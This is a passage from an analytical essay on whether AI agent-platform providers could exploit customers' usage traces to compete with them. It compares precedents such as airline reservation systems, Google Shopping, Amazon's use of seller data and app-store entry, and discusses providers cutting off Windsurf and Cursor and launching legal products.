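Information about which hauliers tend to have empty lorries might go stale at 30 per cent a month, in which case the rival would have 99 per cent of the incumbent's stock within a year. Knowledge of customs procedures might go stale at only 2 per cent a month, and the rival would then have 22 per cent after one year and 52 per cent after three. The rival's agents would probably catch up in quality sooner, because agents usually learn the most from the first examples of a task.

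These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Where knowledge goes stale quickly, old records give an incumbent little protection, and the advantage depends on who hosts the brokers now. An incumbent that kept all its brokers would stay ahead even though nearly everything it knew last year was useless. Switching costs can therefore protect an informational advantage that wouldn't last by itself.

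General models also improve without any records from the sector. A better model may infer that a cheap haulier is risky before a weekend, much as speech recognition stopped needing practice with each speaker. But it can't infer from general ability alone which haulier left the fish standing. A better model might also extract more from the same traces, so progress could make knowledge of common practice less valuable and private records more valuable.

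A rival can also buy knowledge of how brokers work. Giving 20 brokers a free year would cost it £800,000 in lost fees, at £40,000 each. It would start receiving their traces at once, but would still need their permission to learn from them. Retired dispatchers could supply much of the general know-how for about the same money. Old traces would be harder to buy. Brokers that kept copies could pass them on, but the ban on using a provider's outputs to train competing models might prevent the rival from training on them.

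The industry has also changed faster than know-how does in most sectors. Okta, which sells login-management software, counts three waves of business AI in four years, each of which changed how platforms won customers. The first, code completion, began in June 2022, and ChatGPT started the second five months later. A provider with excellent records of how people used chatbots in 2024 may have learned little about running agents.

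### Running an open-weight model

A firm can keep all its traces from model companies by running an open-weight model on machines it controls. Whether this is practical depends partly on how much worse open-weight models are than closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

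How far open models lag depends on the task and the test. Barry found a longer lag in computer security (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) than Raschka's general figure. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Kimi might be about six months behind.

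Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months, but finds that closed models have one of their clearest advantages in professional knowledge work, the kind a broker or insurer would want done. There Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means winning about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. For routine bookings, a firm might well accept that difference in return for keeping its records.

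Few firms seem to have made that choice. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that only 6.4 per cent of businesses that spend on AI used open models. Ramp thinks the true share is lower, because it counted firms that pay for services offering both open and closed models, but it could also have missed firms that run a model on their own machines. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, found that 79 per cent of the developers it surveyed used open models, though many were presumably experimenting. It also found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which it attributes more to a lack of good tools around them than to their ability. This makes leaving an agent platform harder still, since the broker would have to replace the platform as well as the model.

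Dinneen and Vagle describe a feedback loop in which customers' information helps the labs pull away from open-weight models. The figures don't show a steadily widening gap. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026, though several releases between them were further behind. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the labs say they haven't started training on enterprise customers' data by default. But customers can still turn to open-weight models, the alternative that the loop is supposed to remove.

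With a private model, the fish broker would keep its knowledge to itself, but it would lose whatever the platform had learned from the other 100 brokers. Better software wouldn't fix that loss. Where pooled knowledge is valuable, each broker has a reason to stay on the platform even if all of them would be better off leaving together.

### When the lead would last

How long the provider's advantage must last depends on how the provider uses it. It can raise a broker's fee at the next contract renewal, using that month's data. Opening its own brokerage might take two years, because it would have to hire staff and win hauliers' trust, and by then the prices in its first traces would be too old to be useful.

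For the longer plan to work, the provider would need knowledge that either changes slowly or is continually renewed by customers who stay. Rivals would have to be unable to get comparable records, which is most likely when each firm gives all of a particular job to one platform and keeps no usable copy of the records. The knowledge would also have to be beyond what a better general model or hired experts could supply.

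Knowing how customers work is unlikely to give a provider a lasting advantage in freight broking. Rates and the availability of spare lorries change daily, and a rival could hire from the many retired dispatchers and attract 20 brokers with a discount. A provider that hosted nearly all the brokers and made leaving expensive might still stay ahead.

Insurance claims are a better example of an advantage that could last. A claim for a back injury can take five years to settle, so an insurer may not know until then whether its AI agent was right to refuse an early offer. A rival platform that starts today can hire experienced claims handlers, but it would still have to wait for the outcomes. But if the insurer has kept its own traces of the agent's work and matched them to the settlements, it could give the rival all five years of data at once.

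## How earlier platforms used their customers' data

Premise 5 requires that the provider can use what it knows against its customers. An insurer's agent platform could know more about back injuries than anyone else and still do nothing with that knowledge. Agent platforms are too new to have much of a track record, but other companies have long hosted businesses they also competed with, and there is good evidence about what some of them did.

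### Four kinds of conduct

Complaints about these companies tend to mix four kinds of conduct. A platform can use its customers' non-public data, meaning information they reveal only because they use the platform. It can copy their products. It can favour its own products in what it displays or the access it gives, which is called self-preferencing. Or it can cut customers off. The fish broker's platform, for example, might use the broker's margins to decide how much to charge it, start a similar chilled-freight service, recommend that service to shippers ahead of the broker's, or close the broker's account.

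Each of these can happen without the others. In 2002, Apple added the functions of Watson, another company's search program, to its own program, Sherlock. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) explains that developers have called this kind of copying "sherlocking" ever since. Watson was already on sale, so Apple could see what it did without any private data. Twitter cut off Meerkat, an app for broadcasting live video to one's Twitter followers, without copying it. According to *Friends or foes?* (Zhu, 2019), Meerkat vanished after Twitter bought a competing app, Periscope, and ended Meerkat's access to the data on who followed whom.

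A platform can also use a customer's private data without copying its product, for instance to set its fees. *A Competition Law & Economics Analysis of Sherlocking* (Colangelo, 2024) points out that bans on exploiting business users' data may cover any business decision that relies on the data, even one that doesn't involve copying. But a promise about data would not have saved the live-streaming app Meerkat, because Twitter harmed it by cutting off its access to data on who followed whom.

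### Airline reservation systems

In 1976, American Airlines and United Airlines began installing terminals for their computer reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies. A travel agent could use one terminal to look up and book flights on many airlines, including competitors of the airline that owned the system. By the early 1980s, most agencies depended on such a system, and Sabre and Apollo were the largest.

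The owners listed their own flights first. Busy travel agents rarely looked far down the list, and estimates suggest that about 70 to 90 per cent of bookings came from the first screen. A competitor's flight on the third screen was therefore unlikely to be booked, even if it was better timed. American's president, Robert Crandall, testified that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place".

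The systems also recorded the bookings that agencies made on other airlines. Competitors complained that an owner could see which agencies sold many of their tickets and offer those agencies extra commission to switch. It could also see within days whether a competitor's fare cut was working. The evidence for display bias was much stronger than the evidence that owners used booking records this way, because anyone with a terminal could see the order of the flights, but only the owner knew what it did with the records.

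In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, barred the owners of reservation systems from ranking flights by airline in their main displays and from charging some airlines higher booking fees than others. If an owner produced marketing data from the bookings, it had to offer the data to the other airlines on the same terms. Sharing the data was a tolerable remedy for the owners' informational advantage in the airline industry, where schedules and fares are published anyway. A similar rule for agent platforms would let all 101 brokers see one another's customers and margins, and most of them would probably prefer that only the provider had that information.

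A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985. The rules removed the crudest bias, but agencies continued to book a disproportionate number of flights on the airline that supplied their terminal, a pattern the industry called the halo effect. Competing airlines also sued American and United under antitrust law but lost on appeal in 1991, when the court held that gaining an advantage in air travel from a reservation system was not by itself illegal monopolisation. The government let the last of the rules lapse in 2004, by which time the airlines had sold most of their stakes in the systems.

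American and United used their airline reservation systems to favour their own flights, and perhaps to exploit competitors' data. They were already airlines, so they didn't need to copy anyone.

### Google Shopping

Google favoured its own comparison-shopping service in much the same way. These services show what different retailers charge for the same product, and in the 2000s several companies offering one relied on Google's search engine for visitors. In June 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search to promote its own service.

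The Commission found that Google displayed its own results in a prominent box at or near the top of the page, while its ranking algorithms, which didn't apply to its own service, pushed competing services down. On average, even the highest-ranked competitor appeared on the fourth page of results, and the first page received about 95 per cent of clicks. Traffic to some competitors fell suddenly, by as much as 85 per cent in the United Kingdom and 92 per cent in Germany.

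Google lost its appeal at the EU's General Court in 2021, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed its final appeal in September 2024. The judges found Google's conduct illegal because of the circumstances, including how much competitors depended on traffic from Google and how hard that traffic was to replace. They said that a dominant company does not break the law merely by treating its own products better than a competitor's.

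The Google Shopping case was about where results appeared on the page, although people sometimes cite it as a precedent for the misuse of customers' data. Google could have placed the results as it did without learning anything confidential from the competing services, so a ban on using their data would have changed nothing.

### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon is the main precedent for data misuse. It has sold products itself since the 1990s, and since 2000 it has run Marketplace, where other merchants sell to Amazon's customers. It can compete with a merchant by buying the same product from the manufacturer and reselling it, or by launching a similar product under one of its own brands, such as Amazon Basics.

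In 2019 an Amazon lawyer told Congress, "We don't use individual seller data directly to compete" (quoted in Progressive Policy Institute, *Amazon, Antitrust, and Private Label Goods*, 2020). In April 2020 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing former staff and internal documents, reported that employees in Amazon's own-brand business had used individual sellers' data to compete. In one example, the *Journal* reported that an Amazon employee had obtained a detailed report on sales of a car-boot organiser sold by Fortem, a small Brooklyn company, before Amazon launched its own versions.

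Amazon's policy barred its own-brand staff from looking at individual merchants' data but allowed them to use aggregated data, which could mean data on any product with at least two sellers. One merchant, Fortem, accounted for 99.95 per cent of its organiser's sales, so the aggregated data for that product were almost entirely Fortem's. A system like Anthropic's Clio, which discards groups with too few accounts, would have the same problem if one account supplied nearly all the records in a group.

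Amazon said that such conduct would violate its policy and opened an internal investigation. In July 2020, its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, told Congress that he could not guarantee that nobody had ever broken the policy.

In November 2020 the European Commission sent Amazon preliminary findings alleging a broader and more routine use of sellers' data in France and Germany. It said that sellers' order numbers, revenues and other non-public data flowed into the automated systems of Amazon's retail business, which used them to decide what to sell and at what price. *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Commission's charge that Amazon used the data "to avoid the normal risks of retail competition". If the Commission was right, using sellers' data was a normal part of Amazon's retail business and didn't require anyone to break a rule and open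 a Fortem report. The Commission closed the case in December 2022 in return for commitments from Amazon, without reaching a final finding.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. The main allegations differ from those in the other two cases, though the three are often mentioned together. The FTC says Amazon punishes merchants who offer lower prices elsewhere, in effect makes them use its warehouses to qualify for Prime delivery, and biases its search results towards its own products. In 2024 the judge let most of the case go ahead, and the court later set the trial for February 2027. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2025 was in a separate case about how it signed people up for Prime.

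There is fairly strong public evidence that some Amazon employees used individual merchants' data, but it comes from a newspaper's sources and has not been tested at trial. No court or regulator has made a final finding in these cases on whether they did.

#### Which products Amazon chose to sell

Outsiders can see which products Amazon started selling, though not what its staff looked at. In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) collected data on 163,853 products that only outside merchants were selling on Amazon's US site in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3 per cent.

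Amazon tended to choose products that sold well and had good reviews. Its odds of entering were 25 per cent higher for a product with an average rating above four stars than for one with no ratings. It also preferred more expensive products with low shipping costs. It was less likely to enter where sellers had to answer a lot of customers' questions, perhaps because it would have had to answer them itself.

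Zhu and Liu compared each product Amazon had entered with a similar one it had not entered. The products Amazon had entered were priced about the same, but their shipping was $1.84 cheaper on average and they sold better. Their original merchants were 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped selling them. Merchants who had faced Amazon's entry also cut the total number of products they offered on the site by 24.1 per cent, compared with merchants who had not. This is a large response, since Amazon had typically entered only one or two of an affected merchant's products.

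This doesn't show that Amazon used private data, because its sales ranks and reviews are public and an outsider could have used them to pick many of the same products. Zhu and Liu doubt that the pattern is a coincidence, partly because Amazon executives told the journalist Brad Stone that the company used Marketplace to learn what to sell. But some merchants pay Amazon to store and deliver their goods, which gives Amazon even more information about them, yet Amazon was less likely to start selling these merchants' products itself. The odds were about 8 per cent lower once Zhu and Liu took other differences between products into account. Amazon was already earning more from these merchants' sales, and this seems to have mattered more than the extra information.

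Crawford and colleagues had much better data. Amazon gave them a record of every sale in the Home & Kitchen department of its German site from July 2016 to May 2021. Amazon also paid them for their time and could review the paper to protect confidential information, but they report that the company had no role in the design, analysis or writing.

Crawford and colleagues looked at products that a single outside merchant had introduced and Amazon later began to sell. In the 40 weeks after Amazon entered, the outside merchants charged slightly less, and their products were in stock less often. The study found no effect on the merchants' total revenue or on how many of them sold the product. Amazon typically sold only 3 to 7 per cent of what the merchants had sold before, and it dropped 40 per cent of the products within the 40 weeks. Amazon's own brands, the subject of the *Journal*'s story,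 earned 0.3 per cent of the department's revenue.

Merchants who had introduced successful products later introduced fewer new ones if Amazon entered, a result similar to Zhu and Liu's, but the decline was larger after a big outside merchant entered. Crawford and colleagues attribute both declines to regression to the mean, since a merchant who has just had a hit will probably do less well next time, whoever enters. Zhu and Liu's comparison with merchants of similar products partly guards against this, but they matched the products rather than the merchants.

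Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their setting made it hard to establish cause and effect. They excluded cases in which Amazon entered early in a product's life, since the same surge in demand could have attracted both Amazon and more buyers. This was sensible, but it removed the cases in which private sales figures would have been most useful, because the product's success was not yet obvious to everyone. Their analysis of Amazon's choices also combined the figures of all the merchants selling a product, so it could not show whether Amazon had looked at an individual merchant's figures.

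### What app developers did

Studies of app stores look at another possible harm, that businesses will stop improving products that the platform might copy. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, used Google's tendency to follow Apple to separate the effects of fearing entry from those of entry itself. Google entered the same market in 84 per cent of the 31 cases in which Apple had released a product that competed with its developers' apps. So when Apple releases a podcast app for the iPhone, the makers of podcast apps for Android, Google's system, have reason to worry.

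Wen and Zhu studied three such cases: flashlights, podcasts, and a feature called Guided Access. Compared with unaffected developers, threatened developers updated the apps at risk 5.1 per cent less and raised their prices by 1.8 per cent, apparently to make money while they could. They shifted their effort to other apps, updating their existing ones 4 per cent more and releasing more new ones. Developers whose threatened apps were popular instead improved those apps more, perhaps to defend themselves against Google or to attract a buyer. Wen and Zhu call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, because more apps of the same kind, such as flashlights, may have been of little use.

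Google's actual entry into photography, by contrast, led developers of photography apps to add new features more often. Google released Google Photos in May 2015 without announcing it beforehand. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps for three months before and after the release. They used the developers' release notes to identify major updates, those that added new features. After Google entered, the chance that a photography app would have a major update in a given month rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to the entertainment apps. This is a large increase, since only 1.8 per cent of all monthly observations included a major update. The published version reports the same increase with a slightly different sample of 6,620 apps.

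Foerderer and colleagues think Google Photos drew attention to photography apps in general. Competing apps received more reviews, which their developers could use as a source of ideas. Adding the increase in reviews to their statistical model reduced the estimated effect of Google's entry on updates by a little over a third. They found no sign that developers were responding to falling ratings. Three months is a short time, though, and a burst of updates after a powerful competitor arrives might not last.

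Leyden's study helps explain why the results differ so much. It covers 23 cases in which Apple entered a market on its own App Store between 2016 and 2021, and uses similar Android apps for comparison. Leyden used a language model to measure how closely each app's description matched Apple's product. In many markets, Apple's entry had no statistically significant effect on several outcomes, especially those related to quality. The effects that did appear were concentrated among the apps most like Apple's and were often negative.

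The way Apple entered also mattered. Competing developers raised their prices by an average of $0.15 when Apple released a separate app, and by $1.17 when it built the function into the iPhone's operating system. The share of free apps fell by 1.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.5 in the second. A free app has trouble competing with something every iPhone already does, so the developers who remain may be those with customers willing to pay for more.

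Developers' options also affected how they responded. Kapacinskaite (2024), in *Competing with the platform*, found that after Apple released its Files app, developers who also worked on another platform repositioned their products, while those who depended on Apple committed further to their existing positions. Developers showed no comparable response when Microsoft and SanDisk, which don't run the App Store, entered the same market. So developers seem to regard a platform's owner as a different kind of competitor.

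All these studies measure the effects of a platform's entry, whatever information the platform used. They show that platforms often enter their customers' markets and that this can hurt close competitors, but they don't show how much private data increases the frequency of entry or the harm.

### When a ban on using data encourages innovation

*Insider Imitation* (Madsen and Vellodi, 2022) presents a theoretical model of a platform that can copy the products sold on it. An entrepreneur can pay to develop a product without knowing how well it will sell. If she does, the platform sees the demand as soon as the product is on sale and can pay a fixed cost to copy it. The platform announces in advance which products it will copy. It wants to copy profitable products, but if it copies too many, entrepreneurs will stop inventing them, and it will lose both the commissions and the products.

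With access to the data, the platform's best policy is to copy every product whose demand exceeds some threshold and leave the rest alone. A ban on using the data may not protect entrepreneurs, because the platform can still copy products, though it must choose them without the data.

Suppose that copying a product with average demand brings the platform an extra £100,000 and takes £100,000 from the entrepreneur, and that the copy costs £50,000 to develop. For a product with α times the average demand, the platform gains £100,000 × α minus £50,000, and the entrepreneur loses £100,000 × α. If the platform decides not to copy the product, each £1 it leaves with the entrepreneur therefore costs it

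1 − 1/(2α)

pounds. That is 50p for an average product. It is less for a weak product, because the platform also saves the cost of a copy that would have earned little, and close to £1 for a hit.

In one market, 1 product in 20 is a hit with 15 times the average demand, and the other 19 each have about a quarter of the average. Copying any of those 19 would lose money, so a platform with the data copies only hits. It can therefore encourage entrepreneurs only by not copying some hits, which costs it about 97p for every £1 entrepreneurs keep. A platform banned from using the data can't tell which products are hits, but it can promise to copy fewer products overall, which costs it only 50p per £1. Because encouraging entrepreneurs costs the platform less under a ban, it copies less, and they invent more.

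In another market, half the products have 0.8 times the average demand and half have 1.2 times. If the platform can use the data, it can encourage entrepreneurs by not copying the weaker half, at a cost of about 38p per £1. Banning use of the data raises that cost to 50p, so the platform has less reason to refrain from copying, and entrepreneurs invent less.

A ban also makes each entrepreneur worth less to the platform, which then has less reason to attract them. This second effect always discourages innovation. In the market with rare hits, a platform with the data can copy only the hits, and earns an average of £72,500 from copying for each product that entrepreneurs develop. Without the data, it earns £50,000, because it also spends money copying duds. Madsen and Vellodi prove that a ban still increases innovation if enough of the total demand comes from very successful products. They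 call such markets "experimental". In "incremental" markets, where most products do moderately well, a ban reduces innovation.

They also consider a temporary ban, which they call a data patent, that stops the platform from using the data on a new product for a fixed period. A long enough data patent always produces more innovation than a permanent ban, because the entrepreneur keeps her early profits and the platform can still expect to gain later. For several common patterns of demand, a short data patent also does better than no rule. In the version published in 2025, Madsen and Vellodi conclude that rules about which data the platform sees and when can always improve on the simple choice between a ban and no ban.

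The model assumes that the platform would find it profitable to copy an average product even without data. If it wouldn't, a ban would stop the copying, and innovation would be as high as it could be. An AI provider considering freight may be closer to that case, since few companies would open a brokerage without data. The model also assumes that the platform keeps to its announced policy on copying, and that it wants its customers to invent things because it earns more when they do, as Amazon does by taking a percentage of each sale. A provider that charges by the token earns the same from a brilliant booking as from a mediocre one, so it has less reason to protect inventive brokers.

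### Contract manufacturers

Amazon and Apple learned which of their customers' products were popular. A contract manufacturer, which makes products for other companies to sell under their own names, learns how to make its customers' products. *When Your Contract Manufacturer Becomes Your Competitor* (Arruñada and Vázquez, 2006) warned companies about the risks of hiring one.

The Shanghai carmaker SAIC started by building cars for Volkswagen and General Motors. *Is the Future in Contract Manufacturing?* (Arruñada, 2009) gives SAIC as an example of a manufacturer that learned the business from its customers and then began selling its own cars. But SAIC did not get everything it needed from those customers. It bought the drawings for three Rover models from MG Rover, a British carmaker that had gone bankrupt.

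BenQ, a Taiwanese electronics company, made mobile phones for Motorola. When it began selling phones in China under its own name, Motorola moved its orders to other manufacturers. In 2005 BenQ took over the phone business of the German company Siemens, which came with factories and an established brand. BenQ's German subsidiary became insolvent about a year later.

BenQ's failure seems closer to the usual result than SAIC's success. A University of Michigan article, *When a supplier becomes a competitor* (2015), describes research by Zhixi Wan and a colleague, Wu, on suppliers that start competing with their customers. Wu expects most of them to fail, as most entrepreneurs do, because the move is expensive and may not pay off. He suggests that a customer could pay its supplier enough to make the risk unattractive, but would have to weigh this against its own interests. The fish broker can't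 do this, because any fee increase it could afford would make no difference to a company the size of OpenAI.

Selling phones requires much more than knowing how to make them. Motorola had a brand, relationships with phone networks, and influence over what people would want next year, and BenQ could learn little about these from making phones. Similarly, a provider that runs a broker's agents can see how the broker books lorries, but the hauliers and shippers deal with the broker.

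### From shops and factories to agents

An agent platform sees more of how its customers work than any of these companies did, but often less of the results. Amazon knew how many boot organisers Fortem sold and what it earned on each one, but not how Fortem had designed them or found a factory. The traces on an agent platform record how the work is done, but they may not show whether the fish arrived or the shipper used the broker again. Amazon's data was therefore more useful than traces for deciding which market to enter, but less useful for learning how to operate in it. A provider that also runs the agents in a broker's accounts department may be able to see both the work and its results.

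It was also very cheap for Amazon to act on what it knew. It already had warehouses and millions of shoppers, so it could start selling a kettle and stop a few months later if the kettle sold badly. Opening a brokerage would be a much bigger decision for a provider. But a provider could use a broker's data to set the fees it charges that broker, which would be as cheap as anything Amazon did and harder for outsiders to detect.

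Amazon's policy on merchants' data is an uncomfortable precedent for the providers' promises. Those promises are stronger because they are in contracts with customers and generally cover training, not just one team's access to reports. But Amazon also had a policy, which its lawyer described to Congress, and the *Journal* still found former employees who said they had got around it. The policy was weak in Fortem's case because it made an exception for aggregated data, and providers' terms make similar exceptions for usage statistics and automated labels.

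Self-preferencing in display is less of a threat to the broker at present, because shippers don't look for brokers on the platform that runs the broker's agents. That could change if shippers start asking their own agents to find a broker. A shipper whose agent reports only that it has booked a lorry would not know which brokers the agent had passed over, whereas a travel agent in 1983 could press a key to see the next screen. Self-preferencing in access could happen sooner, for example if a provider gave its own freight service a better model than it sold to brokers. Cutting a broker off would be more drastic, because the broker's agents would stop working that day.

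The closest match to Apple's developers is not the broker but a software company that sells brokers a tool for comparing haulage quotes, built on a provider's model. The provider can see from usage alone that the tool is popular, and can build the same function into its own agent without hiring dispatchers or owning lorries.

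## AI providers that compete with their customers

Several real software companies have been in the position of the imaginary company with the quote-comparison tool. Since early 2025, AI model providers have launched products for programmers and lawyers in markets where their customers were already selling software. Anthropic and OpenAI have each restricted a customer's access to their models because of who owned the customer or was about to buy it. Providers are therefore willing to compete with firms that depend on them, but it is much harder to establish whether they use those firms' knowledge to do so.

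### Coding tools

When Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, it was competing with its own customers. Code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf already offered Anthropic's models to their users.

In early June, soon after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew almost all of Windsurf's capacity for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf stopped offering those models to free and trial users, except those with their own Anthropic account, and discounted a Google model to make up for the loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the reported purchase was the main reason, since it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", but he also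 mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because The American Bazaar reports that Cursor and other coding tools seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not.

The purchase fell through in July 2025. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, bought what remained of Windsurf and announced that Windsurf had regained access to Anthropic's models. In August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI itself, saying OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code in breach of its terms.

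A year later OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor. As Constantin reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), SpaceX had just bought Cursor for $60 billion in stock, and the two had already released a model together, Grok 4.5. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, and said that Cursor would not get OpenAI's next model, Astra. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, and cited the conduct of two companies that SpaceX now owns. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms.

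Cursor could withstand the loss of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌* (鲍) reports that they carried only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, according to its co-founder, and that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic was thus willing to supply Cursor under SpaceX, although it had refused to supply Windsurf under OpenAI. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, suggests that Anthropic did not want to endanger its access to SpaceX's computing power. IDC also thinks that OpenAI's withdrawal strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent, which OpenAI's statement doesn't mention as a motive.

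The providers didn't need to know anything about how Windsurf or Cursor worked in order to cut them off. If anything, they worried that a competitor would learn from their models.

There is also no public evidence that Anthropic built Claude Code from what Cursor's and Windsurf's users sent it. It had little need to, because GitHub's Copilot had been on sale since 2022 and anyone could see that programmers would pay for AI tools. A model company also employs many programmers, who know the work and can test a new tool all day. Its success in coding is weak evidence of how quickly it could learn freight, because it employs no freight dispatchers.

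### Legal software

In early February 2026, Anthropic released a legal plugin for Claude Cowork. A plugin is a package of skills and connections for one kind of work, and this one reviewed contracts, sorted non-disclosure agreements and drafted routine replies. Marchese reports in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* that shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, fell by more than 17 per cent in Toronto on 3 February.

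Three weeks later, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters appeared on a customer panel at an Anthropic event. His company had used Anthropic's tools to rebuild its legal agent, CoCounsel. The same day, LexisNexis, its main competitor, added Anthropic's plugin to one of its products. Thomson Reuters' shares had fallen because of investors' fears rather than any loss of customers. Law Gazette reports that they recovered by 11 per cent after these events.

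Anthropic expanded its offer into Claude for Legal in May. Google followed with Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August, OpenAI with Astra for Law in September, and Microsoft with Copilot for Legal on 15 October. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) finds that all four products have essentially the same design, with a set of legal skills and connections to the specialist products lawyers already use.

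The best-known customer in this market is Harvey, which sells legal AI to law firms and offers them Anthropic's models among others. Investors valued Harvey at $8 billion in February and at $15.5 billion in September, four months after Claude for Legal came out. According to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026), it had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue, and its customers included 80 of the 100 largest law firms. Harvey had also introduced Tenet, an open-weight model that it had trained further, which should make the company less dependent on its suppliers.

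Smaller companies may be doing worse. Mark Allen, who runs legal operations at the property site Zillow, told Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) that some existing products are "glorified prompts". A company that sells little more than good instructions for another company's model has nothing else to rely on when the model's owner publishes its own instructions.

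#### How the providers knew what to build

*Claude per il settore legale* (2026), the Italian edition of Anthropic's May announcement, is the nearest thing to evidence that customers' use guided any of these launches. It describes lawyers as the most engaged Cowork users in any kind of knowledge work, and adds that Anthropic is now building on that. So Anthropic compared professions by how much they used its product, and expanded where use was heaviest. But these lawyers were using Anthropic's own product, and Anthropic dates their enthusiasm to the months after its first legal plugin. Their use can therefore explain the expansion in May but not the original decision to enter the legal market. Anthropic could also count active lawyers without reading their contracts.

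By then, Harvey's valuation was public, so a provider needed no private data to conclude that lawyers would pay for AI.

Providers also hired people who knew the field. OpenAI recruited a co-founder of Ironclad, a contract-software company, to lead its legal business. Practice Source's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* notes that Ironclad had built its contract-review features on OpenAI's models and that OpenAI had been an Ironclad customer. OpenAI thus acquired some of a customer's knowledge by hiring a person who had it. It would have learned much less from Ironclad's traces about what legal departments want and what they refuse to buy. Microsoft built its skills with legal engineers and tested them on its own lawyers.

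General improvements in the models helped too. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a test of 55 professional subfields, some of them legal, up from 53.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits "targeted training for professional environments" as well as better use of computers. Hired professionals can write the examples needed for such training, as the bankers did.

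Licensed data matters less for building these products than for running them. Court judgments and statutes are largely public, and when a lawyer needs a commercial database, the agent can connect to it through the publisher.

Anthropic's plugins are some evidence against copying. Anthropic distributes them through GitHub, a site for sharing code, so a suspicious customer can look through them for its own methods. ComplexDiscovery's *Claude for Legal Arrives and the Legal AI Stack Gets Re-Segmented Overnight* explains that each plugin begins by interviewing the legal team about its playbook, its house style, how much risk it accepts and who has to approve what. A provider that had copied law firms' playbooks could have supplied a good one ready-made. But playbooks may differ so much between firms that no firm would want another's, in which case there was little worth copying. The team's answers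 also give the platform another record of how the firm works.

No public evidence shows that any of the four providers built its legal product from customers' content. The four have different customers and could have seen different things, yet their products are similar, which suggests that private knowledge played a small part. They may have copied one another. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that some executives fear providers will use what they learn to build competing products, and that many security experts suspect providers have subtler ways to learn than training. That is possible, but the suspicion isn't tied to any of these launches. Former employees and internal documents made the allegations against Amazon credible, and no similar evidence has come out about a model provider.

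### Finance, design and implementation

There is less evidence from fields other than law. Anthropic's February release included 11 plugins, one of them for finance. Cottrill Research's *Is the Strong Reaction to Anthropic's Move Into Legal Overhyped?* notes that shares in London Stock Exchange Group fell 13 per cent and shares in the credit-reporting company Experian fell 7 per cent. But a plugin contains no share prices or credit records. It could make the software around such data less valuable, while the companies that own the data could still charge for it. As in law, there is no public evidence that a customer's methods went into the finance plugin.

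Anthropic also sells tools for design, security and science, according to the product menu beside its *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026). Figma is the customer with the clearest reason to worry about the design tool. It competes with Anthropic in design software, and in 2025 it built a feature that uses an Anthropic model to make apps from written prompts. This doesn't show that Anthropic learned anything about design software from Figma's use of the model, or that Figma has lost business.

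Providers' forward-deployed engineers help customers implement AI products, which consultancies such as HCLTech also do. But the products may create more business for the consultancies than the engineers take away. Sheena Ferrari, who has run legal operations at several technology companies, told Bloomberg Government that she would have to hire somebody to set up Anthropic's legal plugin properly. There is little public evidence on whether providers' engineers reuse one customer's methods when working for the next.

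### The advantage of owning the interface

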